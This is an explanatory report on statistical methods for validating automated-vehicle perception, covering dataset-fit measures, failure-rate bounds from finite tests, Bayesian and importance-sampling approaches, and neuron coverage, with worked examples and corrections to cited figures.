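If engineers drew 200 independent approaches at random from the target, χ² would exceed 5.99 in only 5% of cases. Since 4.67 is lower, they cannot reject the hypothesis that the dataset follows the target. If the dataset had ten times as many approaches in the same proportions, χ² would also be ten times larger, at 46.7, and the engineers would have to reject the same mix. The test checks for evidence of any difference, however small.

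The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the shares directly. With P for the target share of a bin and Q for its share in the dataset,

D = Σ P ln(P/Q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.55) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.22) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.23) = 0.013

A value of zero means the two distributions are identical, whatever the size of the dataset. The divergence rises sharply when the dataset lacks something that the target contains, and it becomes infinite if a bin is empty. Stefani and colleagues avoid this by giving each empty bin a share of one in a million. If the dataset had no approaches at night, the night bin would contribute 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.000001), or about 3.8. With a floor of one in a billion, it would contribute 5.9. Values for datasets with empty bins are therefore comparable only if they were calculated with the same floor.

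Cramér's V removes the effect of sample size from χ². For a comparison with a target, Stefani and colleagues define it as

V = √(χ²/n) = √(4.67/200) = 0.15

where n is the number of records. It is also 0.15 for the dataset of 2,000 approaches. In this form V can exceed 1. With k equally likely bins, its maximum is √(k − 1), so two values are comparable only if they come from similar numbers of bins.

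The bands that Stefani and colleagues propose for the two measures are:

| Rating | Divergence D | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.05 | below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

The invented dataset is "excellent" by its divergence and "good" by its V, but it could still lead engineers to conclude wrongly that a perception function meets the crossing's limit of one missed pedestrian in 10,000. If the function misses one pedestrian in 2,500 at night and one in 100,000 otherwise, its expected miss rate is 0.997 in 10,000 with the dataset's mix but 1.27 in 10,000 with the target mix. The rating bands come from general statistical practice, not from any failure rate, and Stefani and colleagues want future versions to set stricter bands for parameters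 that matter more to safety.

### Two trials in aviation

EASA and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace tried goodness-of-fit tests in ForMuLA, a joint project that reported in 2023. According to Stefani and colleagues, the partners worked on a system that predicts how much longer a component will last. They compared the durations of flight phases with the bell-shaped distributions prescribed in the ODD. Their main example was the chi-squared test, but they also used others, including the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves and needs no bins.

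The test gave only a pass or fail result, which the project team found unsatisfactory. It could reject data that visibly matched the target. Changing the significance level could reverse the result, but the team would then have had to justify the new level. Bins with few or no expected records made the test less reliable, as did the limited size of the dataset.

Stefani and colleagues had the opposite problem in their August 2026 study, which had too much data for the chi-squared test. They used 1.97 million rows of existing simulation data for each of two experimental collision avoidance systems, VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart, which advises pilots to turn. The time left until the aircraft are closest was almost perfectly uniform, as intended, but the test rejected uniformity for every number of bins they tried, with p-values many orders of magnitude below the usual 0.05. They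 therefore dropped the test as a criterion and kept the divergence and V.

The results for relative altitude show that a variable can be well covered but badly matched. The data spanned 93% of the permitted range and filled 89.65% of the bins, yet the divergence was 1.04, more than twice the threshold for "fail". (The study reports 100 bins, which cannot produce a figure of 89.65%.) In most of the simulated encounters, the relative altitude was within 500 feet, whereas the target was a broad bell curve extending 2,800 feet in each direction.

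However, the target may be wrong. Stefani and colleagues had no operational data, so they assumed the bell curve, and they concede that realistic encounters concentrate at small differences in altitude. Adding encounters with large differences in altitude would improve the dataset's score but might make the dataset less realistic.

The printed values of V also need checking before use. For relative altitude, V is 0.168, which counts as "good", although the divergence is a clear "fail". Stefani and colleagues attribute such disagreements to the divergence's sensitivity to empty bins, but under their own formula the two figures cannot both be right. Squaring 0.168 gives χ²/n = 0.028. An empty bin adds its whole target share to χ²/n, so the empty bins can hold at most 2.8% of the target. Even if one bin held all of it, the floor of one in a million would limit its contribution to the divergence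 to 0.028 × ln(0.028/0.000001), or about 0.3, compared with the printed divergence of 1.04.

A likely explanation is that the researchers also divided χ² by the number of bins minus one, which they mention in their discussion but not in the formula. Undoing this division, with 100 bins, multiplies each V by about 10:

| Variable | Bins filled | Divergence | Printed V | V by the published formula |
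|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to closest point (vertical system) | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 | 0.013 |
| Relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.04 | 0.168 | 1.67 |
| Own vertical speed | 64.35% | 1.55 | 0.236 | 2.35 |
| Bearing of the other aircraft | 99.41% | 1.12 | 0.278 | 2.77 |
| Relative heading | 95.29% | 1.16 | 0.556 | 5.54 |

With these corrected figures, the same four variables fail on both measures, so the measures no longer disagree. The correction also makes the printed figures for distance and time in the horizontal system consistent with each other. But the correction remains a conjecture, because it does not work for the other aircraft's speed, which had only 20 bins.

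The study's conclusion about altitude holds either way, because Stefani and colleagues require every bin to contain at least one record before they consider the two measures, and altitude does not meet that requirement.

### Matching several conditions at once

Stefani and colleagues compare each variable with its target separately. A dataset can pass all such comparisons and still have the wrong combinations, as in this example with the operating environment used earlier:

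| Condition at the crossing | Target share | Share in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Fine, day | 40% | 30% |
| Fine, night | 30% | 40% |
| Rain, day | 20% | 30% |
| Rain, night | 10% | 0% |

Rain makes up 30% of both columns and night 40%, so all the measures give a perfect score for weather and for light. But the dataset contains no rainy nights, and the total variation distance between the two joint distributions is 20%. A pairwise coverage count would detect the missing combination, but adding a single rainy-night approach would satisfy the count and leave the mix almost unchanged.

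One remedy is to compare the share of every combination, but this requires a target share for each. The Warwick team's example has five conditions with two values each, which gives 32 combinations and 31 shares to estimate, since the last follows from the others. They reduce the work with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which conditions depend on which others. In their network, road type influences the weather and speed, and time of day influences the amount of traffic. The network requires only eight numbers, from which a program calculates all 32 shares.

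The saving comes from assuming that all other pairs of conditions are unrelated or linked only through these dependencies. In this network, weather doesn't depend on the time of day, so the share of rainy nights is the share of rain multiplied by the share of night. If rain falls more often at night in a particular city, the target will be too low for rainy nights, the combination that worries the engineers. The team recommends varying such assumptions to see how much the result changes.

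Even a Bayesian network becomes hard to maintain for a realistic ODD, because each new condition can require changes to many probability tables. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a report from the German testing company ITPower Solutions, proposes that developers specify only how often each value occurs on its own and describe the dependencies with simple functions. Algorithms then fill in the tables and recalculate them after every change. The report shows how to model weather, track and signals this way for automatic train operation. Its author cites his own experiments as evidence that even a rough model of the frequencies gives better test results than a combinatorial selection.

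He also proposes that developers keep splitting a class of conditions until the system is about equally likely to fail on any record in it. If the detector misses far more pedestrians in dark coats than in light ones, the class "rain, night" is too coarse, because a dataset could have the right share of rainy nights but too few dark coats. He admits that developers can hardly follow this rule systematically, since they would have to know the failure rates before testing.

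### Proportional sampling and deliberate oversampling

A dataset that matches the mix of conditions met in operation gives a direct estimate of the overall miss rate, but it contains few examples of rare dangers. If low sun occurs in one approach out of 1,000, a proportional set of 30,000 approaches has about 30 with low sun. Passing all 30 supports only the claim that the miss rate in low sun is below about one in 10.

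The engineers could instead collect 3,000 low-sun approaches and 27,000 others. If the function passes all 3,000, they can claim a miss rate of about one in 1,000 in low sun. But the overall result would be misleading. If the function misses one pedestrian in 100 in low sun and one in 100,000 otherwise, its miss rate in operation is about one in 50,000. In the oversampled dataset it is about one in 1,000, which is 50 times too high. Engineers can correct for this by weighting the results by the target shares, though this makes the estimate less precise. The correction works only if the target shares are right and the dataset includes records for every condition in the target.

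This is why one dataset seldom serves both purposes, and why Cappi and colleagues accept oversampling in training but not in tests of operational performance. Even mild oversampling quickly changes the mix. In its scenarios, the Warwick team gave bad weather a weight of 1.4, urban roads 1.3, night 1.25, heavy traffic 1.2 and low speed 1.15. If each weight applies to its own condition in turn, the share of scenarios with all five conditions rises from 1.7% to 3.2%.

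Stratified sampling is a more controlled form of oversampling. Engineers divide the conditions into groups, called strata, and set the number of records for each. Within a stratum, they keep the proportions expected in operation. The 3,000 approaches in low sun, for example, should include adults, children and wheelchair users in the proportions found at crossings in low sun. If the engineers filmed all 3,000 with one adult actor, they would learn little about how the system performs with other people.

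Strata are also necessary when a requirement applies to each group of people separately. The ITPower report gives the example of a train that is allowed to miss a person on the track in at most one case in 100 million. If light-skinned and dark-skinned people are equally common, a system that misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million would roughly meet this limit on average, even though it misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often.

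### Choosing frames by risk

Teams that already have a large archive can also rank its recordings by danger and examine the top of the list. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, tested such a method at Cariad, Volkswagen's software company. RISC stands for "risk-informed slice coverage", and a slice is a named subset of the data, such as night scenes. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model, here GPT-5.5 Thinking, suggests dangerous conditions, and an engineer reviews the list.
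2. The engineer gives each slice a weight that rises with the severity of a miss, the frequency of the condition, the difficulty of detection and the danger that people will trust the system too much.
3. A program tags the frames using simple signals, such as brightness for night or the height of a detected person for small pedestrians.
4. It adds up the weights of each frame's slices and selects the frames with the highest totals.

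Hüger applied this to 1,000 front-camera frames from the Zenseact Open Dataset and selected 200. For comparison, he selected 200 at random and 200 with a simple hand-written rule. He then ran YOLOv8n, a small pedestrian detector, on all three sets.

| Slice | Weight | Share of all 1,000 frames | Share of the random set | Share of the risk-based set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian near or behind a vehicle | 0.23 | 12.2% | 15.0% | 61.0% |
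| Night or low light | 0.19 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Small or distant pedestrian | 0.15 | 24.9% | 23.5% | 83.0% |
| Glare | 0.11 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Crowd | 0.08 | 2.6% | 2.0% | 12.5% |
| Motion blur | 0.05 | 10.0% | 9.5% | 10.5% |

A critical failure occurred in 98.5% of the risk-based frames, compared with 34.0% of the random frames and 35.0% of those chosen by the hand-written rule. Most of this difference follows from the definition of a critical failure, which requires that the detector miss at least one pedestrian and that the frame belong to at least one slice. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 belonged to no slice and had a risk score of zero, so they could not count. Even if the detector had missed someone in each of the other 366, a random selection would average only 36.6%, and the random set reached 93% of that maximum. If Hüger had drawn his random frames from those 366, the result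 would probably have been close to that of the risk-based set.

The detector was also too weak for a demanding test of the method. It missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random set, 94.7% in the set chosen by rule and 87.3% in the risk-based set. With miss rates this high, almost any frame with several pedestrians contains a failure. The experiment doesn't show whether the ranking would help engineers find the failures of a detector that misses one pedestrian in 10,000.

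The risk-based set had the lowest miss rate partly because the program based its tags for crowds, small pedestrians and pedestrians near vehicles on the tested detector's own output. If the detector found nobody in a sharp, well-lit frame, the frame scored zero, even if it showed a child beside a parked van. Hüger acknowledges that the tags and the detector may share errors. He used human annotations to count the misses, but these cannot restore a frame that the ranking left out. Engineers could reduce the problem by tagging the frames with a different detector or with the human annotations.

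The archive contained only two night frames and three with glare. The ranking selected both night frames but none with glare, because frames with small pedestrians were more common, had a higher weight and filled the available places. Under Hüger's protocol, developers report such gaps alongside the results. He also suggests combining the ranking with a quota for each slice and a random control sample. A quota would have included the three glare frames. A random sample could also include dangerous conditions that neither the language model nor the engineer listed.

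## Bounding the failure rate from a finite sample

Choosing frames by risk helps engineers find failures, but the requirement for the crossing limits the rate to one missed pedestrian in 10,000 approaches. The calculation behind the pass rule of 30,000 approaches without a miss holds only under assumptions that real driving data often violate.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the perception function misses the pedestrian with the same probability p in every approach, and the approaches are independent. The chance that it completes n approaches without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers look for the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

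(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. After n approaches without a miss, engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 3/n. For 30,000 approaches, the bound is one in 10,000.

The 95% confidence level means that a function whose failure rate exceeds the limit would pass the test less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a function that has passed is 95% likely to be within the limit. If a company submitted only functions that exceed the limit, every one that passed would still exceed it.

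The rule is also hard on good functions. One that misses a pedestrian in 20,000 approaches, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing. To pass nine times out of ten, a function needs a miss rate of about one in 285,000. Engineers can make the test fairer by allowing some misses and recording more approaches:

| Misses allowed | Approaches needed | Chance of passing at half the permitted miss rate |
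|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% |
| 5 | 105,100 | 57% |

Testers have to choose the row before the test. If they plan for no misses, see one, and then extend the test to 47,400 approaches, a function whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

### Miles without an accident

In the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), Simon Burton of Bosch applies the bound to whole cars. German crash statistics give a mean distance of 3.85 million kilometres between collisions. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car does at least as well, a company must drive it 11.6 million kilometres without a collision, about three times that mean.

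Fatal accidents are much rarer. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016) that vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a fatality rate no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The table also gives the same calculation for their injury and crash figures, using their assumed fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

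| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without such an event | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 65 days |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 26 days |

These distances are lower limits because they assume that no failures occur. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone cannot demonstrate safety with respect to deaths.

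Converting the required distance into scenarios does not remove the problem. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* (2019) estimated that the distance corresponds to about ten times as many scenarios as a developer could simulate.

A labelled perception dataset includes misses that don't appear in accident statistics, such as when the car fails to detect a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb. Demonstrating that the car meets the miss limit at the crossing would take 30,000 approaches, while demonstrating the collision budget directly would take 30 million. However, the miss limit relies on the emergency brake.

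### Approaches that are not independent

Testers can easily inflate n by counting frames. Suppose they have 30,000 frames from 300 approaches, with 100 frames each. As a rough guide, N frames in groups of m provide as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent frames, where r is the correlation between the results for two frames in the same group. With r = 0.5, the 30,000 frames are worth about 594 independent ones and support a miss rate of about one in 200. With r = 1, they are worth 300.

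Counting approaches doesn't fully solve this, because approaches can resemble one another. Suppose the function misses every pedestrian at one crossing in 10,000, perhaps because of a mural behind the kerb, but detects everyone elsewhere. Its overall miss rate is one in 10,000. If the engineers record 100 approaches at each of 300 crossings, they have a 97% chance of including no such crossing, so the function passes almost every time. For this kind of fault, they would need 30,000 different crossings.

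A single test also needs to be defined. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows or stops a planned manoeuvre. They count each decision as one observation, however many camera and lidar samples went into it. Even then, they consider the observations approximately independent at best. Their constructed example has 50,000 decisions, which a monitor deciding ten times a second would produce in 83 minutes of driving.

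In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that when test results are dependent, a system with no failures sometimes deserves less confidence than one with a few. One possible explanation is that a long series of passes may be a single lucky result repeated many times, whereas a failure among the passes shows that the results can vary. They also found that assuming independence is sometimes the cautious choice, so engineers cannot account for dependence with a fixed safety margin.

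### A different city or a new version

The bound applies to the mix of conditions in the test. If a condition has share s in the test and share t in operation, the worst case is that all the misses occur where t/s is largest. After n passes, the engineers can then claim only

miss rate in operation < (3/n) × largest value of t/s

In the earlier example of a city where rainy nights account for 30% of approaches instead of 10%, the same 30,000 passes support only an upper bound of three in 10,000 on the miss rate. If the new city has snow and the dataset has none, t/s is infinite, so the test gives no bound.

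According to Burton, engineers have to start testing again every time they change the function or its environment. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise accepts test results as evidence for a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software. A company that updates its cars every month would therefore never complete 275 million miles on one version.

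Replaying recorded approaches makes it easier to restart a test, but EASA warns that a test set may lose its value once engineers use its results to improve the function. Repeated attempts are a problem even if nobody looks at the individual results. Suppose a team tests ten versions whose failure rates are all exactly at the limit and which fail independently of one another. There is a 40% chance that at least one will pass, and the team will want to release that version.

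### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, for example from simulations, design analyses or experience with earlier systems. Bayesian statistics combines this knowledge with the test results. It treats the miss rate as uncertain, describes what the engineers believe about it before the test with a prior distribution, and updates that distribution with each result. The usual method requires a probability for every possible miss rate, which nobody can justify in detail. If the test contains no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on these invented details.

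Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor makes only two statements, for example:

- With confidence θ, the miss rate is no higher than an ambitious design goal ε.
- No system of this kind can have a miss rate below some minimum.

Countless prior distributions agree with these statements. The method finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion about a limit p. For a test without failures, it places probability θ exactly at the goal ε and the rest just above p, where an unacceptable miss rate is hardest to detect. The confidence that the miss rate is below p after n passes is then at least

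θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

At the crossing, p is one in 10,000. With a design goal of one in a million, the engineers need the following number of passes to reach 95% confidence:

| Confidence in the design goal before the test | Approaches needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51,900 |
| 50% | 29,700 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

The same pattern holds for road deaths. If an assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough to show that it is at least as safe as they are. If the assessor is only 10% confident, the car needs 476 million miles without a death, far more than RAND's 275 million.

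The small number of tests in the last rows is therefore justified only if the 90% is. Zhao and colleagues have in mind a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. They would base θ on how often similar systems with similar evidence turned out to be safe. A newly trained pedestrian detector has no such record, so its 90% would be based on little more than the developer's optimism.

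Strong prior confidence also makes the conclusion more sensitive to failures. Suppose the assessor who started at 90% sets the minimum miss rate at one in a billion, and the function misses one pedestrian. The least favourable prior places the 90% at this minimum, where a miss is almost impossible, so the miss undermines the favourable belief. The engineers then need about 123,000 approaches instead of 7,500, while the ordinary calculation requires 47,400. This method also can't support a miss rate below the design goal, however long they test, because neither statement gives a reason to believe the rate is that low.

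The method can also apply existing evidence to a new version or a new city. Suppose version A has driven the 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, B needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, B needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% confidence it needs another 170 million. The 170 million is more than A needed because the assessor has no direct confidence that B meets its design goal, only confidence in the comparison. For a retrained neural network, the assessor would need evidence to justify 99% confidence that it is no worse in any relevant condition.

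Beyond a certain point, extra miles with version A can weaken the case for version B, because A looks so good that the small chance of B being worse dominates the calculation. Salako and Muhammad describe later work by Bishop and colleagues that applies the approach to a gradual rollout, in which safe operation over a limited period justifies the next stage.

Salako and Muhammad examine failure logs that lack detail, such as one that records four monitor failures but not whether the monitor missed dangers or stopped the car for no reason. They prove bounds for both detailed and incomplete logs, and find that an incomplete log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. Detailed logs are hard to obtain because a safe outcome after the monitor intervened does not show that the intervention was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what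 would have happened without it.

### Importance sampling

Another way to need fewer tests is to test dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correct for it. This is the reweighting used earlier for oversampled datasets, in a more general form called importance sampling. If p(x) is the probability of situation x in operation and q(x) its probability in the test, each failure counts with the weight p(x)/q(x):

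estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over all failures

In this invented example, engineers simulate approaches to the crossing and make half of them involve a running child:

| Situation | Share in operation, p | Share in the test, q | Weight p/q | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approach | 99.88% | 50% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Child runs out from behind a van | 0.10% | 50% | 0.002 | 2% |
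| Person carries a large mirror | 0.02% | 0% | none | 50% |

For now, this calculation uses only the first two rows. In 10,000 simulated approaches, about 5,000 involve a running child, and the function misses about 100 of these children. The estimated miss rate is 100 × 0.002 / 10,000, or one miss in 50,000 approaches, with a standard error of about 10%. If situations were drawn at their natural frequency, the engineers would need 5 million approaches to see 100 misses, 500 times as many as with importance sampling.

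This result is wrong because the test omits the people with mirrors in the third row. They add one miss in 10,000 approaches, so the true rate is about one in 8,300 rather than the estimated one in 50,000, and it exceeds the limit for the crossing. More runs of the same test would only shrink the margin of error around the wrong figure. The plain test, with 30,000 approaches in natural proportions, would have had a 97% chance of revealing at least one miss.

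The method requires q(x) to be above zero wherever a failure can occur in operation. Engineers can meet this condition by drawing, for example, 10% of the runs from the natural distribution. But these 1,000 runs would include an average of only 0.2 people with mirrors. About nine tests in ten would still give an estimate of roughly one in 50,000, while most of the others would give roughly one in 1,000, because a single missed mirror carrier has a weight of 10. The method is unbiased, meaning that the average over many such tests is correct, but the engineers run only one test, which would probably give too low an estimate.

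### Accelerated evaluation

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied importance sampling to cars that change lane in front of an automated car. The researchers modelled natural lane changes statistically, shifted the distributions towards riskier ones, and weighted the results to estimate how the automated car would perform in normal traffic. They had tuned the shift by hand in earlier work, but here they used the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly runs a batch of tests and moves the distribution towards the tests that ended badly.

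A distribution with a single peak can concentrate on only one kind of danger. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) therefore describes a mixture of distributions centred on the most likely dangerous cases, so that together they cover every separate region of danger. Building the mixture requires finding these regions first, and a search can miss one.

Longer drives in traffic pose a further difficulty, because many vehicles make a decision many times a second. The weight of a drive is the product of the ratios for all these decisions, and it can vary so much that the estimate becomes useless. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) keeps most of these ratios at one. In its test environment, the surrounding vehicles drive naturally nearly all the time. At critical moments, the environment selects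 one vehicle and makes it more likely to perform a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in.

A neural network learns through reinforcement learning how high this probability should be at each moment. It tries different choices and receives a higher reward as the estimate of the crash rate becomes less variable. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed in a related experiment because crashes are so rare that almost all the training data contained nothing useful. Feng and colleagues removed the uncritical moments, which made up 99.3% of time steps in that experiment, and trained the network on the rest. They call this dense learning.

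They compared the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%:

| Test | Natural traffic | Trained environment | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
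| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the test tracks, a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware reacted to virtual vehicles from a traffic simulator. The speed-ups do not include the effort of training the environment.

For the 400-metre motorway, Feng and colleagues checked the result against 234 million simulated drives in natural traffic. The car crashed in about one in 6 million of these drives and in one in 310 in the trained environment, but the two rates agreed after weighting. This is good evidence that the method works there, but the natural drives contained only about 37 crashes. About four of these, a tenth, could have been of a kind that the trained environment never produced, and the comparison would not have shown it. A similar check wasn't possible with the real car, which would have needed more than 20 million natural tests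 on each track.

In one variant in the study, the network trained on drives from the environment it was currently learning. The crash rate rose during training, which looked like progress, but the finished environment underestimated the true rate and so made driving look safer than it was. The researchers recognised the error because they had the natural drives for comparison, and they avoided it by collecting the training data with a fixed policy.

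### Work from 2025 and 2026

ISO 21448 allows developers to select test routes by how critical they are, for example by driving west every evening to meet low sun. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of ways to reduce testing, notes that the benefit of such routes is hard to quantify and proposes using importance sampling to do so. To use this method, the developer would have to know how often customers drive into low sun compared with the test drivers.

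*Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) selects test cases from a very large study of everyday driving. The method searches for a set that resembles normal traffic and also contains high-risk cases, which eases the conflict between proportional sampling and oversampling.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) tested the gain in precision from importance sampling on a simple adaptive cruise control system. The researchers calculated the starting positions and speeds from which a car should be able to avoid the car in front, assuming it could brake at 8 m/s². They then simulated braking at only 3 m/s². The failures lay in a small region near the edge of the calculated set, which random sampling rarely reaches. Reducing the error by a factor of ten took about 100 times as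 many samples with ordinary sampling, but about ten times as many with importance sampling. The example uses two idealised cars and no camera, so it shows what is possible when the dangerous region is small and easy to describe.

A proposed approval procedure also uses accelerated testing. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) uses an environment in which one selected vehicle challenges the automated car while the others behave naturally, and weights the crashes to estimate the crash rate in normal traffic.

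These weights are only as accurate as the model of natural traffic used to compute them. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, trained a neural network on recorded trajectories to model natural traffic, and described reproducing realistic frequencies in simulation as a long-standing problem. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) criticises simulated crashes in which the other driver stays aggressive to the end, never brakes in an emergency or moves in physically implausible ways, and uses records of real crashes to guide the simulation. If no human would drive as the simulated vehicle does, p(x) is practically zero and the crash should hardly count, but a poor traffic model can give it a substantial weight.

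### Extrapolating from near misses

A test without failures still contains information about how close the system came to failing. Burton suggests using near misses and extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. Suppose the detector adds a pedestrian to the object list if the score is above 0.50. The lowest score is 0.70 in 100 approaches, 0.62 in 1,000 and 0.54 in 10,000. The minimum falls by 0.08 with every tenfold increase in approaches, so it should reach 0.50 after about 32,000. The engineers can therefore estimate a rate of roughly one miss per 32,000 approaches without having seen a miss. The estimate assumes that the trend continues, and it does not cover failures that depart from the trend, such as a person carrying a mirror who receives a score of zero.

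Developers of language models face the same problem, because they test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries and then deploy it to answer billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures the probability that each test query produces a harmful answer, even if the model normally refuses. It fits a line to the ten highest probabilities, after a logarithmic transformation, and extends the line to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. For dangerous chemical and biological information, 72% of forecasts from up to 1,000 queries to as many as 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler statistical model. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average.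 The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases. The paper extrapolates by at most three orders of magnitude and does not test what happens when users' queries differ from the test queries.

### From traffic parameters to sensor signals

Importance sampling requires a value for p(x). Engineers can estimate how often a car cuts in with a gap of 25 metres, but nobody knows the probability of a particular camera image. A model of image probabilities would also have to be extremely accurate. If its ratio p/q were a thousandth of a percent too high for each of a frame's 6.2 million values, the weight of the whole image would be too high by a factor of about 10²⁷.

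The accelerated tests avoid this by varying only the traffic. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, a 2021 forerunner of the *Nature* study, treats realistic sensor inputs and realistic traffic as separate parts of a test environment and varies the traffic's behaviour. Feng and colleagues consider moving objects and road geometry, and suggest adding weather once enough natural data are available. Their crash rates therefore do not show how often the car would miss a pedestrian in glare. Rendering the traffic as camera images would not measure this either, because the weights correct for how often each manoeuvre occurs but not for unrealistic light, paint or clothing.

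Engineers can still use importance sampling on real recordings if they control only a few conditions, as with the oversampled approaches in low sun. They don't need to know the probability of any image, because it cancels out of the ratio as long as the low-sun recordings are otherwise typical of what customers meet. If the team cleans the lens before every trip, the recordings are no longer typical, and the weight for low sun cannot correct for that.

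## Measuring coverage in the network's own features

Engineers can oversample low sun or count pairs of conditions only if someone has listed those conditions. Since 2017, researchers have tried to measure coverage without such a list, using the thousands of internal numbers that a perception network computes from each image before it produces an object list. They hope to count two crossings as different cases when their numbers differ greatly, even if the crossings look alike to an engineer.

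### Neuron coverage

A neuron is a small unit in a network that combines several inputs into one output number, its activation. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced neuron coverage:

neuron coverage = neurons activated above a threshold t by at least one test input / all neurons

(Their printed formula requires the activation for all inputs, but their text means any input, which is also how *RobOT* (2021) defines it.)

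They adapted the idea from code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests execute. For most of the networks they tested, a single random input executed all the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. Here is an invented network with four neurons and two test images:

| Neuron | Adult by day | Empty wet road at night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
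| 4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the images activate neurons 1, 2 and 4, so coverage is 75%. Coverage is 50% with a threshold of 0.75 and 100% with a threshold of 0. An image of an adult on a wet road at night might activate neurons 1 and 2 together for the first time, but it would not raise coverage, because both already count as covered.

DeepXplore is also a program that generates tests:

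1. It takes an unlabelled image that several separately trained networks classify in the same way.
2. It picks one network and changes the image to lower that network's score for the class while keeping the other networks' scores high.
3. At the same time, it raises the activation of a neuron that no test has activated yet.
4. It saves the image once the networks disagree.

DeepXplore limits how it can change an image, for example to making the whole image brighter or darker. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left on the original image but turned right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks. Because it looks for disagreement between networks, it needs no labels, but it cannot find an error that all the networks share.

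### Experiments that questioned neuron coverage

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues examined whether test sets with higher coverage find more faults. They started with sets of 100 images and applied two standard attack algorithms, which change an image slightly to make a network misclassify it. To raise coverage, they added a term that rewards more varied activations, and they tried seven weights for it. The experiment used eight networks, four thresholds and 2,095 test sets.

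Researchers calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of altered images that the network got wrong for each combination of network, attack and threshold. Only two of the 64 correlations were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. As the weight rose from 0 to 100,000, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 35%.

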